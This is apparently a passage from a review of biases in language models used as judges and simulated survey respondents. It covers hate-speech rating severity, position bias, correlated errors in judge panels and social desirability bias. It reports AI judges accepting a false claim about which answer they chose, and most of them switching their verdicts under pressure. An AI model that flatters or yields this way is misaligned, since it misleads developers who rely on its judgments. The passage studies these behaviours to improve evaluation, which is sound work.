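Sachdeva and Boudol used the many-facet Rasch model to place nine AI raters on a scale set by human raters. All nine labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median human rater. They were especially ready to apply the overall label "hate speech", but generally less ready than their overall severity predicted to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide, so a general tendency to answer yes doesn't explain the results well. Examples suggested that the models read the more serious items literally and the overall label broadly.

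Reversing the order of the questions, so that the one about genocide came first, made four of the nine models, the least capable ones, significantly stricter about what counts as hateful. It cut their odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring options by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8.

All nine models also flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the human scale predicted, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. A reward model could learn both patterns, because the target of a comment is part of its text. A developer couldn't rely on agreement between judges to reveal such problems. The models agreed closely on the item about violence (0.76, where 1 is perfect) even though its five options didn't form an orderly scale in their ratings.

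### Telling a judge that it chose the other answer

Wu tested 15 AI judges as well as the people described earlier. Each judge compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. Wu then calmly thanked the judge for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked for more detail. Nine judges went along with this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4% to 33% of the time.

Pressuring the judge had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu described the judge's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the judge should reconsider. Across the 13 models that received the correct version of this message, the median judge switched 91% of the time. Some of that switching is ordinary obedience, since the message asked for a change.

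Most judges apparently noticed the false statement by rereading the conversation. When Wu had them first give only a letter, without reasons, acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four of the 15 judges. For DeepSeek-R1, acceptance rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still caught nearly every false statement, perhaps by comparing the two answers again.

A developer who collects each verdict in a single call avoids both problems, because nobody replies to the judge. The pressure result matters more if the judge reads text that includes a user's opinion of the answers. But Wu's messages were addressed to the judge, so they don't show how strongly it would follow an opinion a user had expressed to a different chatbot.

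### Socially desirable answers from simulated people

In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had three language models answer ten questions from a 2020 American election survey. Each model played 5,441 respondents with different ages, politics and other traits. On average, all three gave the socially desirable answer, such as more public spending on health insurance, more often than the real respondents did.

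The team tried four changes to the prompt:

- **Neutral wording in the third person**, asking what "this respondent" would think, brought two of the three models closer to the human answers. For GPT-4.1-mini, the average distance from the human answers on a desirability scale fell from 0.20 to 0.15. For Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 0.18 to 0.22.
- **Reversed questions** gave unstable results, partly because some reversals changed the meaning.
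- **An instruction to value logic** had no consistent benefit.
- **A request for sincerity**, with a promise not to judge the answers, didn't help consistently either, and made GPT-4.1-mini worse.

Most of these effects were too uneven to generalize beyond the ten questions, but the third-person wording alone reliably reduced the distance for two models.

The measure has two weaknesses as evidence of social desirability. On all nine questions that had a desirable answer, that answer was also the more left-leaning one, so a political lean would produce much the same gap. The real respondents may also have hidden their views, in which case matching them would mean copying their social desirability bias. Chapala and colleagues didn't test judges. A similar prompt for a judge would ask which answer a typical user would prefer, but that would also change the standard the judge applies.

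### Which corrections carry over

Reversing the order of answers is easier with AI judges than with people, because a judge can compare a pair in both orders in separate calls, with no memory of its first verdict. The developer can then average the results or drop pairs on which they conflict. This check is necessary even with good judges. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. Repeating the prompt with the answers in the same order wouldn't reveal this. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of 21 judges, describes two that scored over 0.95 for consistency on repeated tests but still had a severe position bias.

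Developers can also easily ask a model both wordings of a yes-or-no question, but they need to word the reversal carefully. In the logic tests by Hasan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 78% of the time when questions asked whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", but 21% of the time when they used "not correct" or "not valid". The second form can sound like a request for agreement, and with it the share of questions the model answered yes rose from 10% to 66%. A developer reversing a question about safety should therefore use "unsafe" rather than "not safe".

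Adding judges works less well than adding people, because AI judges make many of the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Repeated samples from one model are the extreme case of correlated errors. Yang, Hou and Yang measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for copies of Qwen3 models, which makes five copies equivalent to about 1.05 independent judges. For the smallest model, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

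Using different models as judges helps, but they share errors, so a panel is equivalent to fewer independent judges than it contains. Ten judges built from five open models, each with two prompts, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was equivalent to 2.2, and all nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items. More capable judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its equivalent from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

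The effective number describes only how much averaging reduces random error. As with human raters, averaging does not remove a bias that every judge shares, and a developer needs specially designed pairs to measure it. AI judges make it affordable to test many such pairs. The sample size in such a test is the number of pairs, not the number of votes. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, ten judges voted on samples of 100 pairs. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a statistically significant result in 79% of samples, but treating each pair as one observation did so in only 52%. A developer who can make 1,000 calls would learn more about a shared bias from one vote on each of 1,000 pairs than from ten votes on each of 100.
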